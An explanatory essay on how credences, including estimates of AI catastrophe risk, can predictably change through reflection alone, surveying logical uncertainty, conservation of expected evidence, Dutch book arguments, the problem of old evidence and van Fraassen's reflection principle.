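# Predictable changes of belief from thinking alone: logical uncertainty and estimates of AI risk

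## What does it mean to change a probability by thinking alone?

People can change their minds about how likely something is just by thinking longer about what they already know. Suppose a researcher writes on Monday that she sees a 10% chance of artificial intelligence causing human extinction, or something about as bad, before 2100. She spends the week rereading her notes and notices that two of her reasons for optimism cannot both be right. On Sunday she writes 20%, though she has run no experiments, tried no new AI systems and talked to nobody. If she could have guessed on Monday that Sunday's number would be higher, should she have written a higher number on Monday?

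A credence is the probability that a person or program gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher's 10% is a credence of 0.1. People discussing AI call this credence p(doom), the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers differ on what counts as comparable and on the end date, so comparing two p(doom) figures requires knowing the definition and end date behind each. A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when AI of some stated ability will exist (say 25% by 2030, 60% by 2040, and the rest later or never). Pure reflection is reasoning during which the reasoner observes, reads and hears nothing new. The researcher's week roughly qualifies, since her notes contain only what she already knew.

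### Coins and digits of pi

Thinking can change a credence because what people know already settles some of the questions they are unsure about. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a long technical paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains this with a computer whose program the onlooker knows. One such computer might pass on the result of a coin toss that happened out of sight, while another works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. An onlooker who has not done the calculation might reasonably give a credence of 0.5 to each possible output of either machine.

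The onlooker is unsure about the coin and the digit in different ways, though. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical. It concerns how the world happens to be, and to resolve it the onlooker has to look at the coin or hear from someone who did. Uncertainty about the digit is logical. The definition of pi fixes the digit, and the onlooker knows the definition, so with enough pencil and paper they can move their credence to 0 or 1 without observing anything new.

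News can also reduce logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues write that when the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The conjecture is a purely logical question, but they learned of Zhang's proof from others, so their change of mind did not come from thinking alone.

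Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty, and p(doom) certainly does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written before GPT-6 existed. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person puts the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their overall p(doom) should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. How capable GPT-6 would be was an empirical question that thinking alone could not settle in 2023, but the 42% follows from numbers the person already holds. Someone who holds all three numbers and still answers "10%" when asked for their p(doom) has probably never done the calculation, and could move from 10% to 42% just by doing it.

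Real estimates are rarely that simple. The 50% usually comes from a long argument about how very capable systems would behave and whether people could correct them. A person can accept every premise of such an argument without having worked out what follows from them. Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070 and decided fairly soon afterward that it was too low.

### What does not count as thinking alone

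Reading somebody else's argument does not count, even when every step of it is deductive and the reader could in principle have found it unaided. The argument came from outside, and the fact that a competent person believes it is itself a piece of evidence. Philosophers call this testimony. A week with one's own notes is pure reflection, then, and a week with other people's essays is not. (Notes that one has completely forgotten are an awkward case. They restore old evidence rather than add any, but to the person reading them it may not feel that way.)

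Trying out a new AI system does not count as thinking alone either, although it can also prompt new thinking. Carlsmith describes a person who, before GPT-6 is released, would put the probability of doom at 20% if the model turned out scary smart and 10% otherwise. With an 80% chance of the scary version, that makes 18% overall. The model then proves as capable as the person expected, and their probability of doom jumps to 50%. By their own earlier numbers, seeing the model justified a move only from 18% to 20%. The other 30 points may have come from something about the model that was more surprising than it seemed, or from thinking that the person could have done years before. Carlsmith suspects that a good part of his own growing worry came from such overdue thinking.

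The passing of time is also an observation, though an easy one to overlook. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone plans a long drive at 3 p.m. and thinks there is a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. As the hour approaches and nobody cancels, their credence that they will have a car accident today should gradually rise. Once the drive is under way, it should fall again because less road remains. Similarly, someone whose timelines are concentrated on the next few years gets evidence every month that the predicted system fails to appear. Over the researcher's single week, the effect on an estimate with an end date of 2100 is too small to matter.

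### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory strictly limits how a person can expect ordinary evidence to change her credences. Let H be a claim and E something she is about to observe or fail to observe.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

If H is true, it is true either along with E or without it, which gives the upper line. The lower line follows from the definition of conditional probability. Suppose she will adopt the credence P(H given E) if she sees E, and P(H given not-E) if she does not. The right-hand side of the lower line is then the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and it equals her current credence. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this result in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Her credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next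 value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

The result concerns only the average. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of a boater going down a river who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the boater's credence in dying is 8%. One mile down, the boater will pass a sign reading "no waterfall" if there is none, and no sign if there is a waterfall.

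| After one mile | Chance | New credence in dying | Change | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 80% | 10% | +2 points | +1.6 |
| Sign reads "no waterfall" | 20% | 0% | −8 points | −1.6 |

The boater should be 80% confident of being more worried a mile from now. Yet the expected shift, the average change a reasoner foresees in its own credence, is exactly zero, because the unlikely large fall offsets the likely small rise.

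The same arithmetic limits how likely a rise of a given size can be. Suppose someone at credence p has a chance q of reaching at least x times p. Those cases alone contribute at least q × x × p to the average, and the average is p, so q can be at most 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The boater's 80% chance of rising from 8% to 10% is exactly the maximum, because the rise is a factor of 1.25 and 1/1.25 is 80%.

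### Three things "predictable" can mean

A change of credence can rationally be predictable in the weak sense that one direction is more likely than the other. In Carlsmith's shortest example, a reader who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper, and should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The same can happen with thinking alone. Someone with no quick way to work out a distant digit of pi should give about a 10% probability to its being a 7, and should expect, with 90% confidence, that a proper calculation will lower that probability to zero.

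People often get this wrong, in technical papers as well as in conversation. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) says informally that the direction in which a rational reasoner's beliefs will change should not be predictable, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. The newspaper reader is a counterexample to both claims. The formula that *Martingale Score* then tests is correct because it concerns the average change.

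The test by He and colleagues uses another meaning of "predictable", in which an outside observer can forecast the shift whether or not the reasoner can. They collected language models' reasoning on many questions and had a separate model score the confidence expressed at the start and at the end. They then fitted a straight line to predict the change from the starting score. If the martingale property holds, the slope should be zero. They mostly found a positive slope, meaning high scores tended to rise and low ones tended to fall.

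People can be reasoning well even when an outsider can forecast how their beliefs will change. Suppose a thousand people each have a credence of 50% in some claim. Each thinks they are equally likely to receive a report that will move them to 80% or one that will move them to 20%, so each has an expected shift of zero. If 900 of them receive the encouraging report and the rest receive the other, the average credence rises to 74%. An analyst who knew how the reports were being distributed could have forecast the rise, even though all thousand people correctly applied Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on evidence. Molavi (2021) proves more generally, in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, that an analyst can require the average later belief to match the earlier one only if people have correct beliefs about how likely each signal is. Without that assumption, any pattern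 of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule, provided that there are finitely many possible answers and people ruled none of them out at the start.

An outside test therefore needs assumptions, and it generally needs a lot of data. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that compares how much a person's credence moves with how much surer the person becomes. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the credence. For a Bayesian whose starting credence is correct, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, if two fair coins are tossed in turn, the claim that both land heads has a starting credence of 1/4 and a starting uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for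 a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

One person's history of beliefs may be little evidence of how well they reason, however. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe, with a small risk of one every day. If he never does, a perfectly rational observer's credence in his victory rises from 50% to 100% in such small steps that the total movement is close to zero. Nobody could tell from that record alone whether the observer was reasoning well or updating too slowly. Pooling many people's records helps. Across more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the gain in certainty warranted. Those forecasters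 could follow the news throughout, so the excess doesn't measure the effect of reflection alone. A single person's p(doom) is especially weak evidence of how well they reason, because it is one person's record on one question that has not yet resolved.

Noise in the recorded probabilities also causes trouble. If the researcher's considered view on Monday was 12% but she carelessly wrote 10%, the change up to Monday will look too small and the change after it too large. Such random slips can make a rational reasoner appear to over-react and then correct itself. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* allows for this by also using the previous reading, which does not share the current reading's error.

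A change of belief is puzzling when the reasoner's own expected shift is not zero. Suppose the researcher, at 10% on Monday, remembers that she usually ends up more worried after going through her notes. She averages over the probabilities she might hold by Sunday and gets 15%. Unlike the boater, she foresees no rare large fall to balance the likely rise. The forecast is also her own, so it doesn't depend on an outsider with better information. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, a 2022 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, concludes that she should go to 15% at once, because whatever she can foresee changing her mind later is already a reason to change it now.

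The essay's advice covers only credences that a person will reach by her own reasoning, so two counterexamples from commenters do little to weaken it. In one, a machine will brainwash its victim into believing the moon is made of green cheese. In the other, a person will have forgotten her password by next week. Both people can foresee their later credences but would be foolish to adopt them now.

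A bigger problem is that the derivation above requires the researcher to observe E and to know in advance which credence each outcome would support. In a week of pure reflection, she observes no E, and she has yet to work out what her notes support. A logically omniscient reasoner, who already knew every consequence of its beliefs, would have kept the same credence all week.

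## Why do the usual rules not apply to someone who has not worked out every consequence?

The usual rules of probability cannot describe the researcher's week because they assume logical omniscience. One rule is that if A implies B, nobody may give A a higher credence than B. Every way for A to be true is also a way for B to be true, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true without A, which cannot be negative.

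The rule causes trouble when A is something everybody knows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible situation, so in the logician's sense everything implies it, including the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain about the digit. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its denial, and the claim must get a credence of 0. The argument works for any theorem, so probability theory requires a credence of 1 in all of them, including those nobody has proved yet. The onlooker who gave a credence of 0.5 to a digit being odd was therefore breaking the rules, even though they had nothing better to go on without a calculation.

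### Losing money on arithmetic

Philosophers often defend the rules with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable by a person's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain will pay anything under 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and will sell one for anything over 70 cents.

Suppose the digit is a 7 and a person gives this a credence of 0.1. She will sell a ticket for 11 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and she will lose 89 cents. She loses in every possible state of the world, because pi has the same digits in all of them. If the digit is a 4, she will pay 9 cents for a ticket that could never have won. Either way, the argument counts her as irrational, and the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that she doesn't, a point that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the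 philosopher Ellery Eells.

A parallel argument uses accuracy instead of money. Each credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. If the digit is a 7, her credence of 0.1 scores 0.81, while a credence of 1 would have scored a perfect 0 in every possible world.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives the example of a first-year logic student checking a formula called Peirce's Law, "((p implies q) implies p) implies p". The student draws up a table with one row for each of the four combinations of truth values, and grows surer of the formula as each row comes out true. By the standard rules, the student should have been certain before drawing up the table, but few people would call the student irrational for being unsure.

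Leonard Savage, an American statistician and a main founder of the modern theory, raised the problem in a 1967 paper, *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*. He wrote that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

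### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

The British statistician I. J. Good suggested in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that coherence, meaning immunity to Dutch books, could depend on how much logic a person knows. In later papers he wrote of "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, which change as a person reasons. For example, a chess player's estimate of her chances changes as she looks further ahead, even though the pieces have not moved.

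The philosopher Ian Hacking worked out a version of the idea in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). The Dutch book argument treats a loss as certain if it occurs in every logically possible world. Hacking replaced those worlds with the ones that are possible as far as the person knows, which he called personally possible. He also set a demanding standard for knowledge, under which a person may know p, know that p implies q, and know that this form of inference is valid, yet not know q because he has never put the pieces together. For that person, a world where q is false is still personally possible, so a bet that wins only in such a world is not a sure loss.

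Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objects that Hacking's standard of rationality is too weak. Hacking's bookie cannot know more than the person betting, so a person who has overlooked an inconsistency in her credences faces only bookies who have overlooked it too. Rationality then requires only that she not know she is incoherent.

### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour showed that the trouble reaches well beyond mathematics. His chapter *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* attacks the view that evidence supports a theory when learning the evidence would raise one's credence in the theory. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the ground that it explained an anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century. Let T be the theory and e the drift. Einstein was already certain of e,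 so P(e) was 1, and so was P(e given T). Bayes' rule then gives:

P(T given e) = P(e given T) × P(T) / P(e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

On this account the drift could not have supported Einstein's theory at all, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replies that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his equations entail the drift. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote the equations down. Garber therefore gives the statement "h entails e" a credence of its own, where h is the hypothesis and e the old evidence. He treats the statement as a sealed unit whose inner logic the probabilities ignore, with one condition: anyone sure of both h and "h entails e" must be sure of e. In his numerical example, a scientist is certain of e and divides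 the rest of her credence like this:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

If she works out that h entails e, only the left-hand column remains, and her credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If she works out that it does not, her credence falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.17, or 0.4 again. Conservation of expected evidence therefore still holds when the reasoner already has a credence in the logical fact she might discover by thinking.

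The researcher with the 10% p(doom) could have been in this position. Suppose that on Monday she had asked herself whether her two reasons for optimism might conflict, and thought this 20% likely. If finding a conflict would raise her p(doom) to 20%, then her Monday figure is right only if finding no conflict would lower it to 7.5%, because 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%. Her expected shift would have been zero, even though she would have learned nothing from outside all week.

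Garber preferred this scheme to Good's evolving probability. As Garber describes Good's approach, a person who discovers that h entails e sets P(e given h) to 1 and then adjusts her other credences until they cohere. She can do that by raising, lowering or keeping her credence in h, so she can't use the rule to predict where that credence will end up. In the Mercury case she doesn't have to change anything, because P(e given h) was already 1.

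Garber's numerical example shows only that such a discovery can raise confidence in a theory. It does so exactly when the scientist thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false (in the table, 75% against 17%), and Garber admits that he found no illuminating general account of when that should be so. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed some conditions, including that merely learning that a theory implies something definite about the phenomenon should not lower anyone's confidence in it. Eells gives a counterexample in which an investigator has a credence of 0.6 in a theory and thinks it is as likely to imply the wrong orbit for Mercury as the right one. If she learns only that it implies one or the other, there is a 50% chance that the theory is refuted, so her credence must fall to 0.5 or lower.

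Eells also thinks Garber drew the line between required and optional knowledge in the wrong place. Garber's scientist must be certain of every tautology that her working language can build from "and", "or" and "not", however long. Yet she may doubt that everything red is red, because the scheme ignores the structure within that sentence. Eells would draw the line by complexity instead, though he did not construct the measure of complexity this would need.

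Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report that many still see the problem of old evidence as one of the most pressing for Bayesian accounts of science. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve it and that a conventional Bayesian solution exists. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises two more recent variants as either unsound or under-motivated. The dispute is about what it takes for evidence to support a theory, and its outcome does not affect the arithmetic in Garber's table, which is correct.

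### Pettigrew's eight worlds

Pettigrew extends Hacking's approach to cover changes of credence over time. A world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by observing, remembering or reasoning. For someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes, the personally possible worlds include some where arithmetic is as usual but there are only finitely many primes.

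Pettigrew argues that logically impossible worlds should count until a person has ruled them out, because any stricter standard would mean blaming people for things they could not see. If only the actual world counted, anyone whose choice turned out worse than some alternative would be irrational, which confuses bad luck with bad reasoning. Rationality means doing as well as one can from one's own limited viewpoint, so a bet that loses in every logically possible world is a sign of irrationality only if the person has already ruled out the impossible worlds in which it wins.

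The resulting rule is Personal Probabilism. Each personally possible world gives every sentence a value of 1 for true or 0 for false, and a person's credences must be a weighted average of those values across her worlds. Suppose she has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but she has not yet paid attention to its structure.

| World | A | B | C, which is "A or B" | Still possible once she sees what C says? | And once she sees that A and B exclude each other? |
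|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | no | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes | yes |
| 6 | false | true | false | no | no |
| 7 | false | false | true | no | no |
| 8 | false | false | false | yes | yes |

While she treats all eight worlds as possible, the rule permits any three credences, so she may be surer of A than of C. Once she sees that C means "A or B", her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in either one, and no higher than the sum of the two. When she also sees that A and B exclude each other, her credence in C must equal that sum, as standard probability theory required from the start.

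Pettigrew describes two ways of learning that can narrow a person's worlds. In the first, she learns that a sentence is true and already had a credence in it, as Garber's scientist does with "h entails e". She should then conditionalise, which means adopting the credences she already held on the supposition that the sentence was true. In the second, reasoning removes worlds directly. When she sees that C means "A or B", worlds 2, 4, 6 and 7 disappear. None of her three sentences is true in exactly the four worlds that remain, so she has no earlier credence to conditionalise on. Adding a fourth sentence that describes the relation would not help, because she would have to understand that sentence before learning it could remove the right worlds.

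For direct removal, Pettigrew recommends superconditioning. The person finds weights for her worlds that reproduce her present credences, deletes the worlds her reasoning has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. In his example, someone who knows what "A or B" means has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She is about to draw up a truth table that will show her whether A and B are both true. Only one set of weights fits her credences: 2/12 on world 1, 1/12 on world 3, 6/12 on world 5 and 3/12 on world 8. If A and B turn out to be both true, her credence in A goes to 1. Otherwise it drops to 1/10. The weighted average is 2/12 × 1 + 10/12 × 1/10, which equals her original 1/4, so conservation holds here as well. Her original credences determined what her credence in "A and B" would have been, although she never had one.

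### What goes wrong when thinking removes worlds

Problems arise when a person's credences do not determine the weights. Suppose a club is about to elect a president, and a member gives a credence of 0.3 to Ana winning, 0.3 to Ben winning and 0.4 to a founder winning. She knows that only one person can win and that Ana and Ben are the club's only founders, but she has never put these facts together. A founder wins only if Ana or Ben wins, so by the standard rules her credence in a founder winning should be 0.6 rather than 0.4.

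A bookie who has noticed can sell her a ticket on Ana and a ticket on Ben for 29 cents each, and buy from her a ticket on the founders for 41 cents. She loses 17 cents whoever wins, because the payouts cancel. Her credences are also less accurate than they need to be. Credences of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.46 would have a lower total squared error whether one of the founders won (0.937 against 0.94) or neither did (0.317 against 0.34).

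Once she notices the connection, she has to change something. She could raise the founders to 0.6, cut Ana and Ben to 0.2 each, or settle somewhere in between. To work out her expected shift beforehand, she would need a probability that her thinking will remove the impossible outcomes. Here are two sets of weights that both reproduce her three credences exactly:

| Outcome | Weights X | Weights Y | Left after she notices? |
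|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wins, and a founder wins | 0.20 | 0.15 | yes |
| Ben wins, and a founder wins | 0.20 | 0.15 | yes |
| Someone else wins, and no founder wins | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes |
| Ana wins, but no founder wins | 0.10 | 0.15 | no |
| Ben wins, but no founder wins | 0.10 | 0.15 | no |
| Someone else wins, but a founder wins | 0 | 0.10 | no |

The outcomes that remain after she notices have a total weight of 0.8 under X and 0.6 under Y. Her credences don't favour either set of weights, so she has no probability to put into the calculation. Superconditioning would raise her credence in "a founder wins" from 0.4 to 0.5 under either set, but this agreement is a coincidence. If her credence had started at 0.5, different weights could have raised it to anywhere from about 0.56 to 1.

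Each set of weights satisfies conservation of expected evidence on its own. Under X, her average later credence in a founder winning is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. But the 20% is the weight she gives to finding out that Ana or Ben can win without a founder winning, a discovery she can never make. An onlooker who knows the club can predict that she will have to revise her numbers if she thinks about the founders at all. She could predict this herself only by asking how "a founder wins" relates to Ana and Ben, and asking that would give her the answer, and with it a reason to revise her numbers right away.

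Pettigrew notes that the arguments for conditionalising because it maximises expected accuracy or expected benefit do not work for direct removal, since the earlier credences do not supply the expectation these arguments require. A Dutch book argument for superconditioning still works, but it applies to plans for responding to what one might learn, and the club member has no plan for noticing a connection that has not occurred to her.

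The researcher is in the club member's position if the conflict between her two reasons never occurred to her on Monday. She then had no credence in a conflict, so she could not have done the calculation that ended in 7.5%. She may still have suspected that her notes contained a mistake or a possibility she had never conceived of, and such a vague suspicion falls between the two cases.

### Omniscience as an ideal

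Some philosophers would keep the old standard and accept that everybody falls short of it. In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane treat credences between 0 and 1 about settled mathematics as incoherent to a degree, which they measure by comparing the loss a bookie could guarantee with the amount at stake. For example, the club member could lose up to 20 cents on three one-dollar tickets, and thinking could reduce that to zero.

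Declan Smithies, in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (2015), defends the view that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. As Pettigrew presents the reasoning for this view, people should believe whatever they have reason to believe, and the truth of a logical law is itself a reason to believe it. Smithies accepts the resulting asymmetry, that ideal rationality requires knowing every logical fact but not every empirical one. Garber had already called that asymmetry absurd, because he thought it no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

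Pettigrew agrees with Smithies that creatures who can reason instantly and without effort should know all of logic. Knowing more can be expected to improve their decisions, though observing the world may still take them effort. People need time and effort to think, and how much thinking is required of them depends on how much time and effort it takes. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and would be irrational to doubt one of its elementary laws, but a student in the first week might not be. The same point answers the complaint that Personal Probabilism excuses people who never bother to think.

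Another philosopher, Sinan Dogramaci, worried in 2018 that a standard tied to each person's own possibilities would require nothing of anyone, since any proposition might be an open question for somebody. Pettigrew replies that the standard still binds each individual. Someone who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and would violate the standard by giving it a credence of 0.5. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's picture leaves out what ordinary people can and cannot infer with limited resources, and this is harder to answer. Pettigrew grants that his theory begins only once a person has learned a logical fact. It doesn't explain how she learns it, which anyone trying to forecast where a week of thinking will lead needs to know.

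Even if Smithies is right about the ideal, the researcher cannot use it to choose a number on Monday, because she has no perfect reasoner to consult. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly criticize proposals that suspend the rule about implication until someone has proved the implication, for leaving open what credence to hold while a person suspects a connection but cannot yet prove it. Their own criterion, logical induction, constrains credences during that period by requiring only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

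## If you can foresee where your thinking will end, should you already be there?

A person who can foresee where her thinking will end should usually be there already, provided she trusts the thinking that will take her there. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who proposed the reflection principle in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. The principle links a person's credence in a claim H today with the credence she will hold later:

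P(H, given that my later credence in H is r) = r

Suppose the researcher asks herself on Monday how likely an AI catastrophe is, supposing that she ends the week at 20%. By van Fraassen's rule she should answer 20%. (Despite its name, the principle covers changes of mind from any cause, not only those that come from pure reflection.)

The rule also fixes Monday's own figure. Her credence on Sunday will be one number or another, so she can divide up her present credence by what that number might be. If she thinks 10% and 20% are equally likely and rules out everything else, then:

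P(H) = 0.5 × P(H given that she ends at 10%) + 0.5 × P(H given that she ends at 20%)

P(H) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

In general, her present credence must equal her expected later credence. This resembles conservation of expected evidence, but it has no term E for the evidence, so she doesn't have to say what she will learn during the week, or even that she will learn anything.

The club member who overlooked the link between Ana, Ben and the founders could use the rule too. She had no credence in the link itself, but she might well know that she is careless about overlapping categories. She could therefore have a credence that her figure for the founders will be higher next week.

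The philosopher Brian Skyrms called such cases black-box learning, because the person knows she will end up with a new credence but assumes nothing about how. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, includes simply thinking about a topic among his examples, along with surprises and experiences that a person cannot put into words. His argument requires that the person can express claims about her own later credence, but not that she can describe what will change it. Michael Goldstein had published a more general argument in 1983 that also covers estimates of quantities, and Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise applies van Fraassen's rule to learning or favourable changes of belief in general. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* is a readable introduction to the wider view, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey. On that view, a person's credences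 at any one time should obey the laws of probability, but they may change without her becoming certain of anything she has observed.

### Selling at 11 cents and buying back at 29

Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book spread out over time, often called a Dutch strategy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.10 in H and is certain that a week of thought will raise it to 0.30. Today a bookie offers her 11 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. She thinks the ticket is worth 10 cents, so she sells. A week later she thinks it is worth 30 cents, so she buys it back from the bookie for 29 cents. She no longer owes anything if H is true, so she has lost 18 cents either way.

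In the earlier bets on pi, the bookie had to know a digit that the other person didn't. Here he only needs to know her forecast of what she will end up believing, and he needn't know more about H than she does.

The strategy also works on someone who is unsure where she will end up. Take the researcher again, with even chances of ending at 10% or 20%, and suppose she stays at 10% on Monday because she thinks her Sunday figure will tell her nothing about H. The bookie can offer her three bets, each exactly fair by her credences at the time. (In practice he would sweeten each one slightly.)

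| Bet | Cents gained if she ends at 20% | Cents gained if she ends at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday she sells a $1 ticket on H for 10 cents, but the sale counts only if she ends at 20% | +10 | 0 |
| On Monday she bets 5 cents, at even odds, that she will end at 20% | +5 | −5 |
| On Sunday, if she is at 20%, she buys the ticket back for 20 cents | −20 | 0 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

She loses 5 cents either way, which matches the 5 points by which she expects her credence to rise. (Collecting on a bet about human extinction would be difficult, but the argument uses betting prices only as a measure of credence.)

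A sure loss is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. Huttegger follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in treating Dutch books as a way of diagnosing inconsistency. The person who goes from 0.10 to 0.30 is putting two prices on one ticket, and she would lose the same 18 cents whether today's price is too low or next week's will be too high. She could remove the conflict by moving to 0.30 now. If she decides instead that her week of thought will mislead her, it would be sensible to keep the 0.10 and do her thinking some other way. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that a person would foresee the loss and refuse the first bet. That would save her 18 cents, but her two prices would still be inconsistent.

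David Christensen doubts that the two credences need to agree. He compares them to the opinions of two people. A bookie could buy a ticket from one person at 11 cents and sell it to the other at 29, and together they would lose 18 cents even though neither had made a mistake. Briggs replies in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that a person needs to agree with her later self more than with a stranger, because otherwise she could not plan or draw inferences over time. This seems right for the researcher, who is planning her week so that she can use its result.

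### When the later self deserves no trust

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers nevertheless find van Fraassen's principle implausible as he stated it, mainly because of counterexamples. In one, by Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not become 99% confident beforehand. In another, by William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will eventually forget the meal. He will then remember only that he has spaghetti at one dinner in ten, so his credence that he had it that night will be 0.1. He should not lower his credence to 0.1 now, while he is eating it.

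A third case involves a bias instead of a breakdown. Maher imagines a magician, Persi, who is so eloquent that he can convince anyone that he knows how a fair coin landed. Beforehand, the listener is 90% sure that Persi will know. Briggs calculates how confident she should be now that the coin lands heads, supposing that Persi will convince her it did. There is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly, so her credence should be 0.95. Once he has convinced her, it will be 1, which is 0.05 too high.

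Briggs turns this into a general correction. Let D be the amount by which a person expects a later credence of r in H to exceed what her evidence will then support. Her credence in H, given that she will later have credence r, should be r − D. For example, the researcher might suspect that a week alone with her notes makes her gloomy, and that if she ends at 20%, four of those percentage points will come from her mood. She should then treat a Sunday figure of 20% as 16%. If she fully trusts the 10% figure, her credence on Monday should be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 16% = 13%.

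By the same arithmetic, if she stays at 10% while expecting to be at 15% on average by Sunday, she must think her Sunday figure will be 5 points too high on average. She may have good reasons for thinking so, but she needs some, because she cannot consistently keep the 10%, forecast the 15% and regard her week of thought as sound.

Luc Bovens's case of the small-town scientist is closer to hers than the drug case is. The scientist has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. He also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Bovens thinks he should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees, and thinks he should already have the doubts he foresees, assuming he expects to get accurate evidence and to judge it well. Briggs has the stronger argument, and I think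 the scientist's colleagues would agree, because a record of failed discoveries is itself evidence about the latest one.

Briggs's proof, however, assumes that the person will conditionalise on true evidence, and a week of pure reflection gives her no new evidence. If she has nothing to conditionalise on, her credences should stay the same. By that standard, correcting a mistake in a sum would count as a lapse, just as taking the drug LSQ does. Treating the result of the sum as evidence, as Garber does, helps only if she already has a credence in that result.

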